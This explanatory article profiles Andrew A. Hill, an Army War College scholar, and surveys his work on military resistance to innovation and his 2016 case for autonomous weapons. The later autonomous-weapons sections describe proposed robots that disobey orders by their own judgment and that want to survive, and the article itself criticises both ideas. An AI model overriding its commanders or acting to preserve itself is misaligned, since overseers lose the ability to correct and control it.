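# Andrew A. Hill: From Business-School Scholar to US Army War College Professor Writing on AI

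## Who is Andrew A. Hill, and how did a business scholar come to teach army officers?

Andrew A. Hill is a management scholar who teaches senior officers and civilian officials at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. Hill has a doctorate from Harvard Business School and works in organization studies, the study of how organizations form, behave and change. Hill taught at the college from 2011 to 2019, later ran a startup program at Lehigh University, and returned to the college in 2023. Hill and a colleague, Stephen Gerras, have written about why armed forces resist new ideas. Hill has also written about AI in war, in a 2016 essay on autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and a 2025 essay on AI advice that commanders cannot understand.

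### The college and its students

The college was founded in 1901 because of the army's performance in the Spanish-American War of 1898. At first it only trained officers for the General Staff, the army's central planning body, and 256 of them completed that training between 1903 and 1917. David C. Hill, Dworak and Wilcox (2024), in *The Forward Edge of the Fifth US Army War College*, argue that this narrow program discouraged innovation and left out the politics and economics of war, and that the First World War showed the need for officers with a broader education. (David C. Hill, the college's commandant in 2024, is a different person from Andrew A. Hill.) The army closed the college during the Second World War and reopened it in 1950.

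A new class begins the resident course every August. The course aims to prepare senior military and civilian leaders "to serve at the strategic level", according to the description of an August 2025 episode of *A Better Peace*, the college's War Room podcast. These students have spent years commanding units and will now advise political leaders, plan campaigns or run large parts of the defense bureaucracy. David C. Hill and colleagues dismiss "380 individual degree programs" as unfeasible, which suggests a class of about 380. More than 80 international officers attend the resident and nonresident programs each year.

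Much of that work is management. The US military had just under 1.5 million people on active duty in the early 2010s, and somebody has to recruit, promote and equip them and decide what they should stop doing. In both of his periods at Carlisle, Hill has belonged to the college's Department of Command, Leadership, and Management, which deals with leading and running such organizations.

The college has published no plain account of why it employs civilian management scholars. The closest is a remark by Lance Betros, then its provost (chief academic officer), in the U.S. Army War College's *Army War College announces first Chair of Strategic Leadership* (2017). Betros wanted "a long-term resident scholar" whose research would shape what the college taught about developing leaders and making organizations effective. A civilian academic can, in principle, stay long enough to build a body of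 work, while serving officers usually move to a new assignment every few years.

### Training, and a study of officers who became chief executives

Hill has three degrees, none in a military subject. The 2017 announcement lists a bachelor's degree from Brigham Young University, a master's in public policy from the University of California and a doctorate in business administration from Harvard Business School. Lehigh University's *Lehigh Fall Bulletin 2022* (2022) gives the University of California campus as Berkeley and the subject of the bachelor's degree as Latin.

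Hill's Harvard DBA was a research doctorate, though the initials can suggest a part-time degree for working executives. According to Harvard Business School's *History Of Excellence*, the school moved from the DBA to a PhD in the 2018–2019 academic year because the new name "more accurately reflects" what its doctoral programs had been doing. That may be why the 2017 announcement calls Hill "PhD" in its first sentence and gives the correct degree further down.

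Hill's public biographies do not give the title, subject or date of the thesis. Hill had probably received the degree by March 2012, when "Dr. Andrew Hill" appeared on the cover form of a student's research paper. The biographies list no teaching or other employment before 2011. Lehigh's bulletin mentions Hill's "experience as a startup founder" but gives no date or company name.

The one study on record from Hill's doctoral years was about chief executives who had served in the military. He worked on it with Boris Groysberg, a Harvard professor, and Toby Johnson, a former army captain and aviator who had become an executive at PepsiCo. Branco, who covered the study for Federal News Radio, reports that the three analyzed the performance of 45 large listed companies led by these veterans and interviewed a dozen of the executives.

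Hill told the station that treating military service as "a monolithic entity" had come to look like a mistake. So the team split the executives by service and asked what officers in each one have to deal with, what skills that is likely to teach, and which industries would later reward those skills. Former navy and air force officers turned out to manage by process and often disliked changing a plan, while former army and marine officers were more flexible. Hill avoided ranking the services and described the aim as finding which firms were "better matches" for which veterans.

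The evidence is thin for a claim about four services. Forty-five companies, even if divided evenly, come to about eleven per service, and people who choose the navy may differ from people who choose the marines before either group has served. But examining the setting in which people learned to succeed, and then what happens when that setting changes, is recognizably the approach of organization studies.

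Neither Hill nor the college has publicly explained how he came to be hired at Carlisle, but the choice is fairly easy to understand. Hill was a business-school researcher who had already studied what the different services teach their officers, and the college needed people who could talk to officers about organizations.

### Early work at Carlisle

Within two years of arriving, Hill was writing about the military's standing with the public. *Self-Interest Well Understood* (Hill, Wong and Gerras, 2013) starts from a puzzle in Gallup's polling. Between 1981 and 2011, the share of Americans with high confidence in the military rose from 50 to 78 percent, while the share with high confidence in Congress fell from 28 to 12 percent. Confidence in organized religion, the Supreme Court and the public schools also fell.

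Their explanation is that Americans came to think well of a professional force they saw as competent, fair and accountable, and also stopped being afraid of it. The country's founders had regarded a standing army as a threat to liberty. But by 2010 active-duty personnel made up only 0.48 percent of the population, down from 1.5 percent in 1970, and the government had closed 350 installations in five rounds between 1989 and 2005, so most people rarely encountered the military. It had also kept out of party politics.

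Part of the argument is less flattering to the military. Since Vietnam, senior officers have mostly given advice in private and then carried out the decision without public dissent. One effect is that when a war goes badly, voters blame the politicians who chose it. The three authors say the public does this "rightly or not", and they remind readers that officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to any administration's policies. That is fairly frank for two civilians and a colleague on the payroll of an army school. They also doubt that other institutions could simply copy the military's methods, the same caution about fit that Hill had shown in the study of chief executives.

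This work overlapped with Hill's teaching. In March 2012, Colonel Sean McKenney submitted *Public Confidence and the U.S. Military*, a research project on the same subject. Its cover form names Hill and the department, presumably because Hill was the adviser.

### The Carlisle Scholars Program and War Room

In 2014 Andrew Hill founded the Carlisle Scholars Program for students who wanted to read and research in depth, write for publication and deal directly with senior leaders. For most of the college's history, every seminar had followed the same lessons on the same schedule, except in a few special programs. David C. Hill and colleagues concede that this did too little for students who already knew the topic well.

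Scholars in the program take an accelerated version of the core curriculum, then spend the rest of the year working together on research that the Chief of Staff of the Army, the service's top general, has directed. Near the end of the year, they present their findings to senior army leaders. The U.S. Army War College says the wider Integrated Research Project program grew out of this one. Ten years after Hill's experiment, the commandant argued for tailored education across the whole college and pointed to more than 17 recent reports that students and faculty had produced for army and joint leaders. Hill was early to this approach, but he can't be credited with everything that followed.

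Hill's second creation was *War Room*, an online journal that the college launched in May 2017 so that students, faculty and alumni could argue about national security and defense. Hill was its first editor-in-chief. One of its earliest podcasts was Hill's June 2017 interview with Major General Bill Rapp, then the commandant, about what war colleges are for. When Hill left, the staff released the interview again with a farewell note at the top. The journal dates that release to August 6, 2019 (Rapp and Hill, 2019).

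The farewell note, in War Room's *Why War Colleges?*, is affectionate and a little teasing. The editors recall Hill's "inevitable push-back against the formal dress code", call the journal a "somewhat-rebellious adolescent", and admit to growing pains in a crowded field of national-security websites. The praise in the note and in the college's announcement of his appointment deserves some discount, since his colleagues wrote one and his employer the other. The journal's survival under later editors is better evidence. Jacqueline Whitt took over as editor-in-chief, and JP Clark was the third person to hold the job, according to an author's biography in War Room.

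### The 2017 chair, and a muddle over titles

The commandant appointed Hill the first Chair of Strategic Leadership in the month the journal launched. The Army War College Foundation funded the chair. By Betros's account, its trustees had noticed that the existing faculty were good but taught so much that they had little time for original research. The chair's holder would teach less and in return produce scholarship, try out new ways of teaching and influence the leadership curriculum. Hill's stated research interest was then innovation and strategy in "complex, adaptive systems", meaning systems whose many parts keep adjusting to one another.

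Betros had spoken of a long-term scholar, but Hill held the chair for only a little over two years before leaving. Editing a new journal must have taken some of the time freed by his lighter teaching load, though no public document shows how he divided it.

Sources differ on Hill's rank before the chair. The 2013 essay's byline lists Hill as "Professor of Organization Studies", and the editors' note in the Naval War College Review's *Winter 2016 Full Issue* (2016), which carried an article by Hill and Gerras, lists both as professors. According to the 2017 announcement, Hill served for six years as "the Professor of Organizational Studies". But a December 2016 byline lists Hill as an associate professor. "Professor of Organization Studies" was probably the name of the post and associate professor Hill's academic rank, but no source confirms this.

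### Lehigh, and the return to Carlisle

Hill's whereabouts between August 2019 and 2022 are not on the public record. Some or all of the startup experience that Lehigh mentioned may date from those years, or it may be older.

In 2022 Lehigh University, in Pennsylvania, was setting up Lehigh Ventures Lab, its first accelerator for young companies. Lisa Getzler, executive director of the university's Baker Institute for entrepreneurship, told Technical.ly during the search for a director that Lehigh already taught students how to develop a product idea but had no way to help them after they launched a company. Getzler hoped to fill the post by midsummer and open in January 2023, with room for about a dozen companies at a time. Each would stay for around six months and work toward its next concrete goal, such as finding funding or a mentor. Hill got the job, and Getzler cited Hill's scholarship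 on strategy for innovation and experience as a founder.

Hill ran the lab for about a year at most, and probably less. Lehigh University's *Stories about Lehigh Ventures Lab* lists the news of his appointment and then that of an interim successor, Chris Kauzmann. A podcast transcript from Lehigh University (2023) dates Kauzmann's appointment to April 2023. Lehigh has not published exact dates or a reason for Hill's departure. Like the scholars program and the journal, the lab continued under other people. Laudenslager (2026) describes a part-time program for students and faculty and a full-time one for companies that already have customers or other signs of progress, both under the director Michael Rinkunas.

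Hill rejoined the War College in 2023. A July 2026 copy of War Room's biography, *Andrew A. Hill*, lists Hill as Professor of Strategic Management in the Department of Command, Leadership, and Management. By September 2025 Hill also held a second named chair. The byline of Hill and Blair's *Alien Oracles* (2025), the essay on AI advice, lists Hill as the General Brehon Burke Somervell chair of management, named for the officer who ran the army's supply services in the Second World War. The July 2026 biography omits that chair but still mentions the one from 2017. There is no public sign that Hill changed posts in 2026.

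## What did Hill and Stephen Gerras say about why armed forces resist new ideas?

Hill and Stephen Gerras argue that armed forces resist new ideas largely because their old ideas have worked. When an organization keeps winning, its members come to treat their assumptions about how to win as laws and find reasons to dismiss contrary evidence. They make this argument most fully in *Systems of Denial* (2016), an article in the Naval War College Review.

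Gerras served in the US Army for more than 25 years and has a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of how people behave at work. By 2016 he was professor of behavioral sciences in the same department as Hill. Hill and Gerras do not say in the article who wrote which parts, but the account of how established companies fail comes from the kind of business research in which Hill trained, and the account of how groups treat an awkward critic is closer to Gerras's field. They adapted the core of the argument from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. They report finding no earlier work on military or business innovation that cited Popper.

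### How success becomes a weakness

Management researchers distinguish exploitation, getting better at what an organization already does, from exploration, trying new approaches that may not work. Organizations that are good at one tend to be bad at the other. Exploitation is the sensible choice while conditions stay the same, and a dominant organization builds its routines around it, but those routines become a problem when conditions change.

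Hill and Gerras use the term "theory of competition" for the assumptions about how to win that an organization is built on. A military's theory shows up in its doctrine, its official guidance on how to fight. Officers need such a theory to decide which facts matter, because nobody can pay attention to everything. But rivals adapt, so no theory of competition is as permanent as a law of physics. Sooner or later a strategic anomaly appears, meaning an event, idea or technology that contradicts the core assumptions. People who rely on the theory to decide which facts matter may well dismiss the anomaly.

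Companies compete every day and can see their sales fall, but armies spend most of their time not fighting, so they have to create competition through war games, simulations and exercises. The people who design these usually share the prevailing theory and tend to imagine wars in which it would succeed. Hill and Gerras thought the US military was especially exposed to this problem because it had gone 25 years without an equal rival, and because Iraq and Afghanistan had done too little to shake its assumptions, "perhaps because they were painful". Hill (2016) made the same complaint that February in *Ignoring the Army's Recent Past Will Not Help it Win Future Wars*, which starts with Hans von Seeckt, the German commander who set up small committees of chosen officers to study the First World War.

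Their business example is Polaroid, the instant-camera company. For sixty years it assumed that people want a printed photograph, which it called "a basic human need", and that they want it immediately. Digital photography was the anomaly, because it confirmed that people wanted pictures at once but refuted the idea that they needed prints. Polaroid had pioneered some of the technology and developed a capable digital camera early on. But a camera without prints did not fit the company's theory, and its last investment in digital photography was a compact ink-jet printer.

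### The three systems of denial

A system of denial is an organization's habitual way of protecting its assumptions from an anomaly. Hill and Gerras describe three, and when one fails, people tend to try the next.

The easiest way to resist a new idea is to attack its source. Defenders of the old idea can say that a critic lacks the credentials, has a bad motive or is an idiot. A common military version is that the critic would agree if they had seen the classified information. Hill and Gerras's example is Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Macgregor, whose 1997 book *Breaking the Phalanx* called for large changes to the army's structure and strategy. Opponents dismissed him as a complainer or a heretic.

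If people can't discredit the source, they can question the evidence, for example by objecting to how it was gathered. Early in the Second World War, American submarine crews repeatedly reported that the Mark 14 torpedo did not work, and the navy's Bureau of Ordnance kept blaming the crews. An officer sent to watch them found no mistakes, yet still blamed them in the report. The navy did not fix the torpedo until the summer of 1943. People may also accept the evidence but say it applies only to others, as Americans did when they attributed France's defeat in Vietnam to its being a declining colonial power.

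A third way to question the evidence is to repeat the experiment badly. In the early twentieth century, a young naval officer named William Sims reported that ships' guns were astonishingly accurate when crews used methods taken from the Royal Navy. The Bureau of Ordnance tested the methods and declared his results impossible because the crew could not raise and lower the gun fast enough. But the Bureau had run its test on land, where the crew did not have the ship's roll to help them move the gun.

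The last system of denial is to revise the theory so that nobody can test it. Suppose a theory predicts that *x* leads to *y*, and one day *x* happens without *y*. The theory's defenders can redefine *x*, redefine *y* (what counts as success), or add a condition, *w*, so that the prediction becomes "*w* and *x* together lead to *y*".

Adding a condition to a theory can be excellent science. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and two mathematicians calculated where that planet should be. Observers found Neptune very close to the spot. They could easily have found nothing there, so the new condition made the theory easier to refute.

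One failed assault would refute the claim that a force with a five-to-one advantage will always succeed in an assault. If officers change the claim to a force "with high morale", they can explain every failure by saying that morale must have been low, which nobody can measure. Hill and Gerras think European strategists did this after the Boer War, in which modern firepower had inflicted terrible losses on attacking British troops. A popular explanation was that the British lacked the proper spirit. Hill and Gerras consider a revision good if it makes the theory more testable.

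The Royal Navy's experience with convoys fits every step of the model. At the start of both world wars, its theory was that victory at sea meant destroying the enemy's fleet. The anomaly was that the German navy avoided that fight and sent submarines against merchant ships. British naval leaders thought protecting trade was unworthy of their attention, and they were slow to gather merchant ships into escorted convoys. Convoys did defeat the submarines in the First World War, but naval planners afterwards stressed that the escorts had sunk only 20 of the 178 German submarines destroyed. They had redefined *y* from getting merchant ships into port, which convoys had done, to sinking submarines. By that measure convoys looked disappointing, and the Royal Navy was happy to forget them and slow to adopt them again in the next war.

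Hill and Gerras accept that all three responses can be legitimate, because some sources are unreliable, some experiments are botched, and some theories need revising. They object when people use these responses to avoid examining the anomaly.

### What leaders can do

The Naval War College Review article offers leaders six practices, roughly in order of cost:

1. Meet regularly with a team to write down three to five core assumptions and the events that would invalidate each one. People are more likely to notice a warning sign that they have already named.
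2. Listen to outsiders, including abrasive ones, and reward officers who spend time in universities, laboratories, private firms or foreign militaries. Experts owe their standing to the existing theory, so they are often the last to see what is wrong with it.
3. Allow more variation, both in planned trials and in unplanned tinkering by the people who use the equipment.
4. Run experiments that can produce a surprise, and persuade everyone that a surprise is welcome.
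5. When an old theory needs changing, change it in a way that makes it easier to refute.
6. Give a promising new idea its own unit, with a real mission that will keep money coming in. This borrows from Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who advised established firms to develop disruptive products in semi-independent units.

The fourth practice is aimed at exercises like Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002. The officers playing the enemy used unexpected tactics and got surprising results. The organizers then reset the game, banned those tactics and produced the outcome they had wanted. Hill and Gerras call this "a squandered opportunity".

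They admit that the sixth practice is hard. The new unit needs staff, serving in it may damage officers' careers, and someone has to defend its budget after its sponsor retires. They also want officers to study logic, scientific reasoning and statistics throughout their careers, because most senior officers have no background in them. A year earlier, Hill had joked that critics propose more education when they "have run out of ideas".

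### Before and after *Systems of Denial*

Hill had made parts of the argument in July 2014 in "Military Innovation through 'Brilliant Mistakes'", an *Army Magazine* article he wrote with Charles D. Allen. Hill and Gerras cite it for the ideas that new facts eventually defeat every theory of competition and that leaders should rethink what counts as winning when they run an experiment. The article's title probably comes from *Brilliant Mistakes*, a 2011 book by Paul Schoemaker that Hill and Gerras also cite.

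Hill alone wrote *Military Innovation and Military Culture*, published in the spring 2015 issue of *Parameters*, the US Army War College's quarterly. In it, he asks why the same military welcomes one innovation and fights another. He argues that calling some innovations "radical" and others "incremental" doesn't help, because people judge how radical a change is by how much trouble the organization has with it. Soldiers' conservatism doesn't fully explain the difference either, because obedience may stifle a new idea at first but also helps it spread once commanders approve it.

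Hill argues that militaries resist innovations that clash with their picture of the ideal combatant, which includes beliefs about honorable fighting, who should make decisions, and how uniform equipment and training should be. Pilots thought a good pilot had to face danger, for instance, so they scorned drone operators. In 1861 James Ripley, the Union army's chief of ordnance, opposed buying more than a small number of repeating rifles for trials. A Henry rifle could fire at least sixteen rounds before reloading, while a competent soldier with a muzzle-loader managed two or three shots a minute. Ripley objected mainly to having so many kinds of weapon and ammunition.

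This is in one respect a better theory than the one that followed, because it makes predictions. It implies, for example, that militaries will resist a change that pushes decisions down to junior ranks or makes units harder to swap for one another. An observer can check this without first deciding whether the innovation was good.

Hill is also more pessimistic about leaders in the culture article. Senior officers are in the best position to encourage new ideas, but they rose to the top by doing well under the old ones. Hill admires one exception, Admiral William Moffett, who built up American naval aviation in the 1920s. Moffett made aviators learn surface warfare and let non-aviators command aviation units, so that flyers could become admirals and the rest of the navy could see their value. A year later, Hill and Gerras used Moffett to support giving new ideas their own organization. Both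 readings may be right, but a separate organization protects an idea from the old culture, while Moffett's career rules tied the aviators to it.

The work has had some readers elsewhere. A Taiwanese army journal printed the culture article beside a Chinese translation in 2017, and a writer in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, repeated its point that innovation undermines standardization. But Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe mentioned neither Hill nor Gerras in *The Innovation Imperative* (2025), their survey of seven schools of thought on military innovation in Small Wars Journal. Revels and Uribe conclude that lasting change happens only when senior leaders drive it, but if Hill is right about how those leaders were chosen, they may be unlikely to do so.

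Hill and Gerras later wrote *Stuff Happens* (2018), which warns strategists against simple stories about causes. It recommends looking at any problem in four ways: through statistical patterns, what would have happened without the supposed cause, the physical process that links cause to effect, and underlying dispositions. A 2016 biographical note said the two were also writing a book on strategic innovation, but there is no clear public sign that it appeared.

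Their earlier essay on public confidence in the military, written with Leonard Wong of the college's Strategic Studies Institute, counts the slow response to the Iraqi insurgency among the military failures that voters tend to blame on politicians. *Systems of Denial* attributes the same delay to the assumption that a liberated people would not attack its liberators. Together, the two works suggest that the US military could hold on to a bad assumption for three years without losing much public support, though neither draws this conclusion.

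### How strong is the argument?

The article's evidence is a set of chosen cases, and in nearly all of them the resisters turned out to be wrong. Hill and Gerras later cautioned in *Stuff Happens* that hindsight encourages a "world-on-rails view of history", in which each event had to follow from the one before. Polaroid, a company built on instant prints, might have collapsed even if its managers had understood digital photography perfectly. Showing that denial made the difference would require comparing Polaroid with similar firms that faced the facts, and the article has no such comparison. It also does not count the new ideas that armies were right to reject.

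Almost any objection to a new idea falls under one of the three systems of denial, and Hill and Gerras grant that such objections are sometimes correct. So we can't tell from the kind of objection whether someone is in denial or being sensible. That makes their theory hard to refute, which is a fault they criticize in others.

The testability rule saves part of the argument. Even without knowing what would happen in 1914, an officer in 1905 could have noticed that nobody can measure "proper spirit". Hill and Gerras give no equally clear rule for judging attacks on the source, or the claim that a foreign example does not apply. The Boer War case is still open to argument. They take it from the historian Tim Travers, and acknowledge in a note that he doubted whether the British experience applied to other armies.

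Hill has also defended some resistance. In the culture article, he and Gerras write that moral objections to an innovation are "often appropriate", and mention the US decision to give up offensive chemical and biological weapons. They also show a little sympathy for Ripley, since a panicked soldier with a repeating rifle could use up all his ammunition in minutes.

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, raises a more serious objection, that a military can innovate and become weaker. His main example, summarized in an article in War Room, the journal Hill founded, is the British army between the world wars. It embraced armored vehicles, created an Experimental Mechanized Force, held inventive exercises and wrote a forward-looking doctrine. But the doctrine proved largely unsuited to the fighting in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, because it relied too much on tanks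 and too little on combined arms, the practice of having tanks, infantry and artillery fight together. The German army also innovated, but by mechanizing the combined-arms tactics it had developed by the end of the First World War.

Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, explains how this happens. A service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its leaders bet on a new capability to close the gap and fund it by cutting older ones before they have good reason to think the new one works. When war comes, the new capability can't do the job alone and the old skills have decayed. Kuo also complains that scholars have studied almost only successful innovations. A comparison of two armies can show that harmful innovation occurs, but not how common it is. According to George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025),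 Kuo was still completing a book on the subject that October.

Hill and Gerras have a partial reply. They warned that armies would create chaos if they dropped an assumption at the first contrary fact. They wanted leaders to be "equal opportunity skeptics", as hard on new ideas as on old ones, and to let rival theories compete on equal terms. A fair contest between all-tank brigades and mixed ones might have exposed the British mistake before the war did.

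But the British army already had an experimental force and inventive exercises, so those practices are not enough. Hill and Gerras open their article by quoting General Martin Dempsey, then the top US military officer, who said that with fixed goals and declining resources it was "imperative that we innovate". Kuo thinks a service is most likely to make a bad bet in this sort of situation. Hill and Gerras give leaders plenty of advice on how to stop protecting an old idea, but they say much less about how much of the old force to keep until the new idea is proven.

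## Why did Hill argue for developing autonomous weapons?

Hill thought autonomous weapons were coming whatever the United States decided, and that the country would be worse off if a rival mastered them first. Hill made this case in *Five Giant Leaps for Robotkind*, a December 2016 article in War on the Rocks written with Gregg Thompson, an army colonel who taught in the same department. Hill and Thompson (2016) urged American leaders to start developing effective lethal autonomous weapons immediately, and proposed five tests for the machines to pass. Thompson had previously directed capability development (deciding what new equipment and methods soldiers need) at an army center at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri.

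### A promise treated as a theory

The essay applies the argument of *Systems of Denial*, published the same year, to a single assumption. It opens with the program for the Army-Navy football game of November 29, 1941, which included a photograph of the battleship USS Arizona with a caption noting that "no battleship has yet been sunk by bombs". Japanese aircraft sank the Arizona eight days later. Hill and Thompson then quote the biologist Stephen Jay Gould: "Impossible is usually defined by our theories, not given by nature." Hill and Gerras also quote Gould in *Systems of Denial*, on how theories shape what people see.

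Hill and Thompson were worried by a promise from Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, that the military would "always have a human being in decision-making" about the use of force. They accepted that machines were not yet good enough at telling targets from bystanders, and that people had good reason to fear killer robots. But they thought officials were using current technical limits, fear and the law of war to declare that lethal AI could never be an effective military capability. They argued that permanently requiring a person to approve each use of force would hold back research.

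They wanted leaders to identify the milestones at which robots would outperform forces built around people, then aim research at those milestones. This would keep the United States ahead militarily and let it enter any later arms control talks about these weapons from a position of strength.

The football program's caption and Carter's promise are different kinds of statement. The caption implied something about what bombs could do, and bombing proved it false. Carter was describing what the department would choose to do, so even a very capable robot would not prove him wrong. A country can know that a weapon would work and still refuse to build it. Hill had noted a year earlier that the United States gave up offensive chemical and biological weapons, but the essay does not address whether autonomous weapons might be a similar case.

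### The five tests

In the hostage rescue test, a team of robots carries out a series of rescues in cramped, confusing spaces where their sensors work badly. They have to tell hostages from captors and, with no time to ask a person, decide whether to kill. They pass if they finish faster and make fewer mistakes than the best human teams. Hill and Thompson do not demand perfection, because well-trained people make mistakes too. This is the only one of the five tests with a clear threshold, but testers would still have to decide how many missed captors count as much as one dead hostage.

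The paratrooper test is named after the American paratroopers who were scattered across Normandy before the D-Day landings and formed units with whoever was nearby. Testers would scatter robots where communications do not work. The robots must form teams, coordinate and achieve an objective without contacting their commanders. Hill and Thompson do not say how quickly the robots must do this or how many may fail.

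In the test named after B.A. Baracus, the mechanic in the 1980s television series *The A-Team*, robots must use the materials at hand to modify or build equipment that overcomes an unexpected problem. Baracus usually solved the team's problems by turning an ordinary vehicle into an armored car. The essay's real-world example is the "rhino" attachment that let American tanks break through the hedgerows of Normandy. Hill and Thompson let the difficulty vary, so a robot could pass by making a simple repair or by building a new vehicle.

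The spontaneous doctrine test checks whether a robotic system can invent new ways to fight. Testers deliberately give the system the wrong organization or equipment for its task and let it experiment. Hill and Thompson cite Vietnam as an example of such adaptation. The Americans did well at first by using helicopters to mass infantry, but the enemy responded by avoiding open battle, and the Americans had to adapt again. Hill and Thompson expect robots to organize themselves differently from people. To pass, the system must find a way of fighting that suits the conditions better, but they set no baseline for "better".

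The disciplined initiative test is the most ambitious. Robots receive orders that do not fit the battlefield, cannot reach their commanders, and must decide whether to obey. In the US military, "disciplined initiative" means departing from orders to serve the commander's larger aim. Hill and Thompson also want robots to refuse orders that are illegal, immoral or excessively risky. The robots pass if their disobedience is justified, but the essay gives no rule for deciding when it is. It also omits an obvious control, which is to give the robots some good orders and see whether they disobey those too.

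Hill and Gerras had argued that a claim is better when it is easier to refute. By that standard, four of the tests need more work, because an enthusiast could count almost any respectable performance as a pass.

The essay closes with two questions for the future. The first is how to build robots that want to survive but will accept certain destruction when they recognize it is the right choice. Hill and Thompson think robots must want to survive because good ones will be expensive. Their model is Spock, who dies to save the ship in *Star Trek II*. The second question is how to make the most of an AI whose "mind" is spread over many machines on land, at sea and in the air. They think militaries divide war into these domains only because human minds are limited.

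The self-preservation idea is the least careful in the essay. A planner can make a robot avoid needless losses by assigning the robot a value, without making it want to live. A robot that wanted to live and was allowed to refuse excessively risky orders would also have a motive to judge its orders too risky.

### What Pentagon policy allowed

Hill and Thompson overstated Pentagon policy when they wrote that it "expressly forbids even the development" of autonomous systems that can select and attack targets when communications fail. Carter had signed the policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as deputy secretary. It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every shot.

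Its clause on lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that a person has selected, and under the clause it could not begin selecting its own after losing contact. A developer could still seek permission for a weapon that did so, but two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review. Supervised autonomous weapons did not need this approval if they were defending crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and did not target people.

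Carter's speech was stricter than the directive he had signed. In practice, though, Hill and Thompson had a point, because a required review may have much the same effect as a ban if developers don't know how to apply for it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, concedes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it was unclear how to start the review or where to ask whether a weapon needed one.

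The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) revised the directive and fixed much of this. It kept the wording on human judgment and the senior review, gave developers an office to apply to, and dropped the clause on lost communications. It also widened the exemptions, so that a supervised autonomous weapon could defend an uncrewed ship against objects such as missiles without senior approval. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

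Two of the new provisions fit badly with the essay's tests. A weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or surroundings change substantially from what officials approved, so a robot that passed the spontaneous doctrine test could need one because it would be inventing unapproved ways to fight. An autonomous weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. A robot using disciplined initiative would have no operator to ask, so it would often have to stop unless its commander's intentions were very broad.

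On June 5, 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). This was the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, in *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement. There is no clear public sign that the update had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

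The memorandum repeats part of Hill and Thompson's argument when it says that competitors are developing autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is hard to reconcile with a robot fighting out of contact.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, although a new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. Hill and Gerras had recommended giving a promising idea its own unit and mission, and the command would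 do this on a very large scale.

### Which of the five abilities exist?

There seems to be no public record of anyone running the five tests as Hill and Thompson wrote them. Outsiders can't learn much from the Pentagon's reviews either, because officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through review.

Fielded weapons have part of what the hostage rescue test requires. The navy's Aegis system and the army's Patriot can both operate with some autonomy, and Scharre classifies Aegis as a supervised autonomous weapon. But these systems shoot at aircraft and missiles, which are far easier to identify than a hostage in a dark room. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. He contrasts these settings with a city street,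 where a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

Test drones have shown some of the paratroopers' ability to continue a mission when cut off. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that drones in its CODE program kept pursuing a mission together when testers degraded or cut their communications. But the drones had begun under a commander's supervision, which is easier than starting out scattered and alone.

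People still seem to be the main source of improvised equipment and new doctrine. Wood and Hamilton note that militaries in the war in Ukraine have adapted their platforms, software and doctrine within days. But soldiers and engineers lead that work, and developers have to retrain the AI models on new battlefield data. There is also no clear public evidence of a weapon that can judge when to disobey, as disciplined initiative requires.

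### The objections

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they would break the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and that nobody would be held responsible when they did. Hill and Thompson have a decent reply to the first point. They admit that the machines of 2016 could not distinguish people well enough, but the hostage rescue test compares future machines with real soldiers, who also make mistakes.

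In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorized fire on it, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because AI computes but does not judge. But human judgment failed that day even with three sources in agreement, so the story supports Hill and Thompson's case for developing autonomous weapons at least as well.

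The Ramos episode is stronger evidence on accountability. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A robot could make fewer mistakes than Ramos's platoon and still leave nobody to accept responsibility for them. The directive puts duties on the people who authorize or operate a weapon, but Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revised version did not adequately address several concerns, including accountability. The essay does not resolve this problem, and its later tests make it worse, because a commander can hardly answer for a robot that has changed its own objective.

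Critics at a hearing in Washington also feared that people would not be able to keep up with AI targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hill and Thompson treat speed as a reason to remove the human. That makes sense in a hostage rescue, where seconds matter, but many other attacks leave time for someone to check.

A second objection is that building these weapons starts an arms race. Hill and Thompson reply that if Americans stand aside, others "may create the nightmarish world that we fear". This is a serious argument, since one country's restraint does not bind its rivals. But their plan to negotiate from strength works only if the leader still wants limits once it is ahead, and if rivals accept limits instead of trying to catch up. Hill and Thompson give no historical example of this, and they do not discuss the danger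 of escalation if opposing machines react to each other faster than political leaders can step in.

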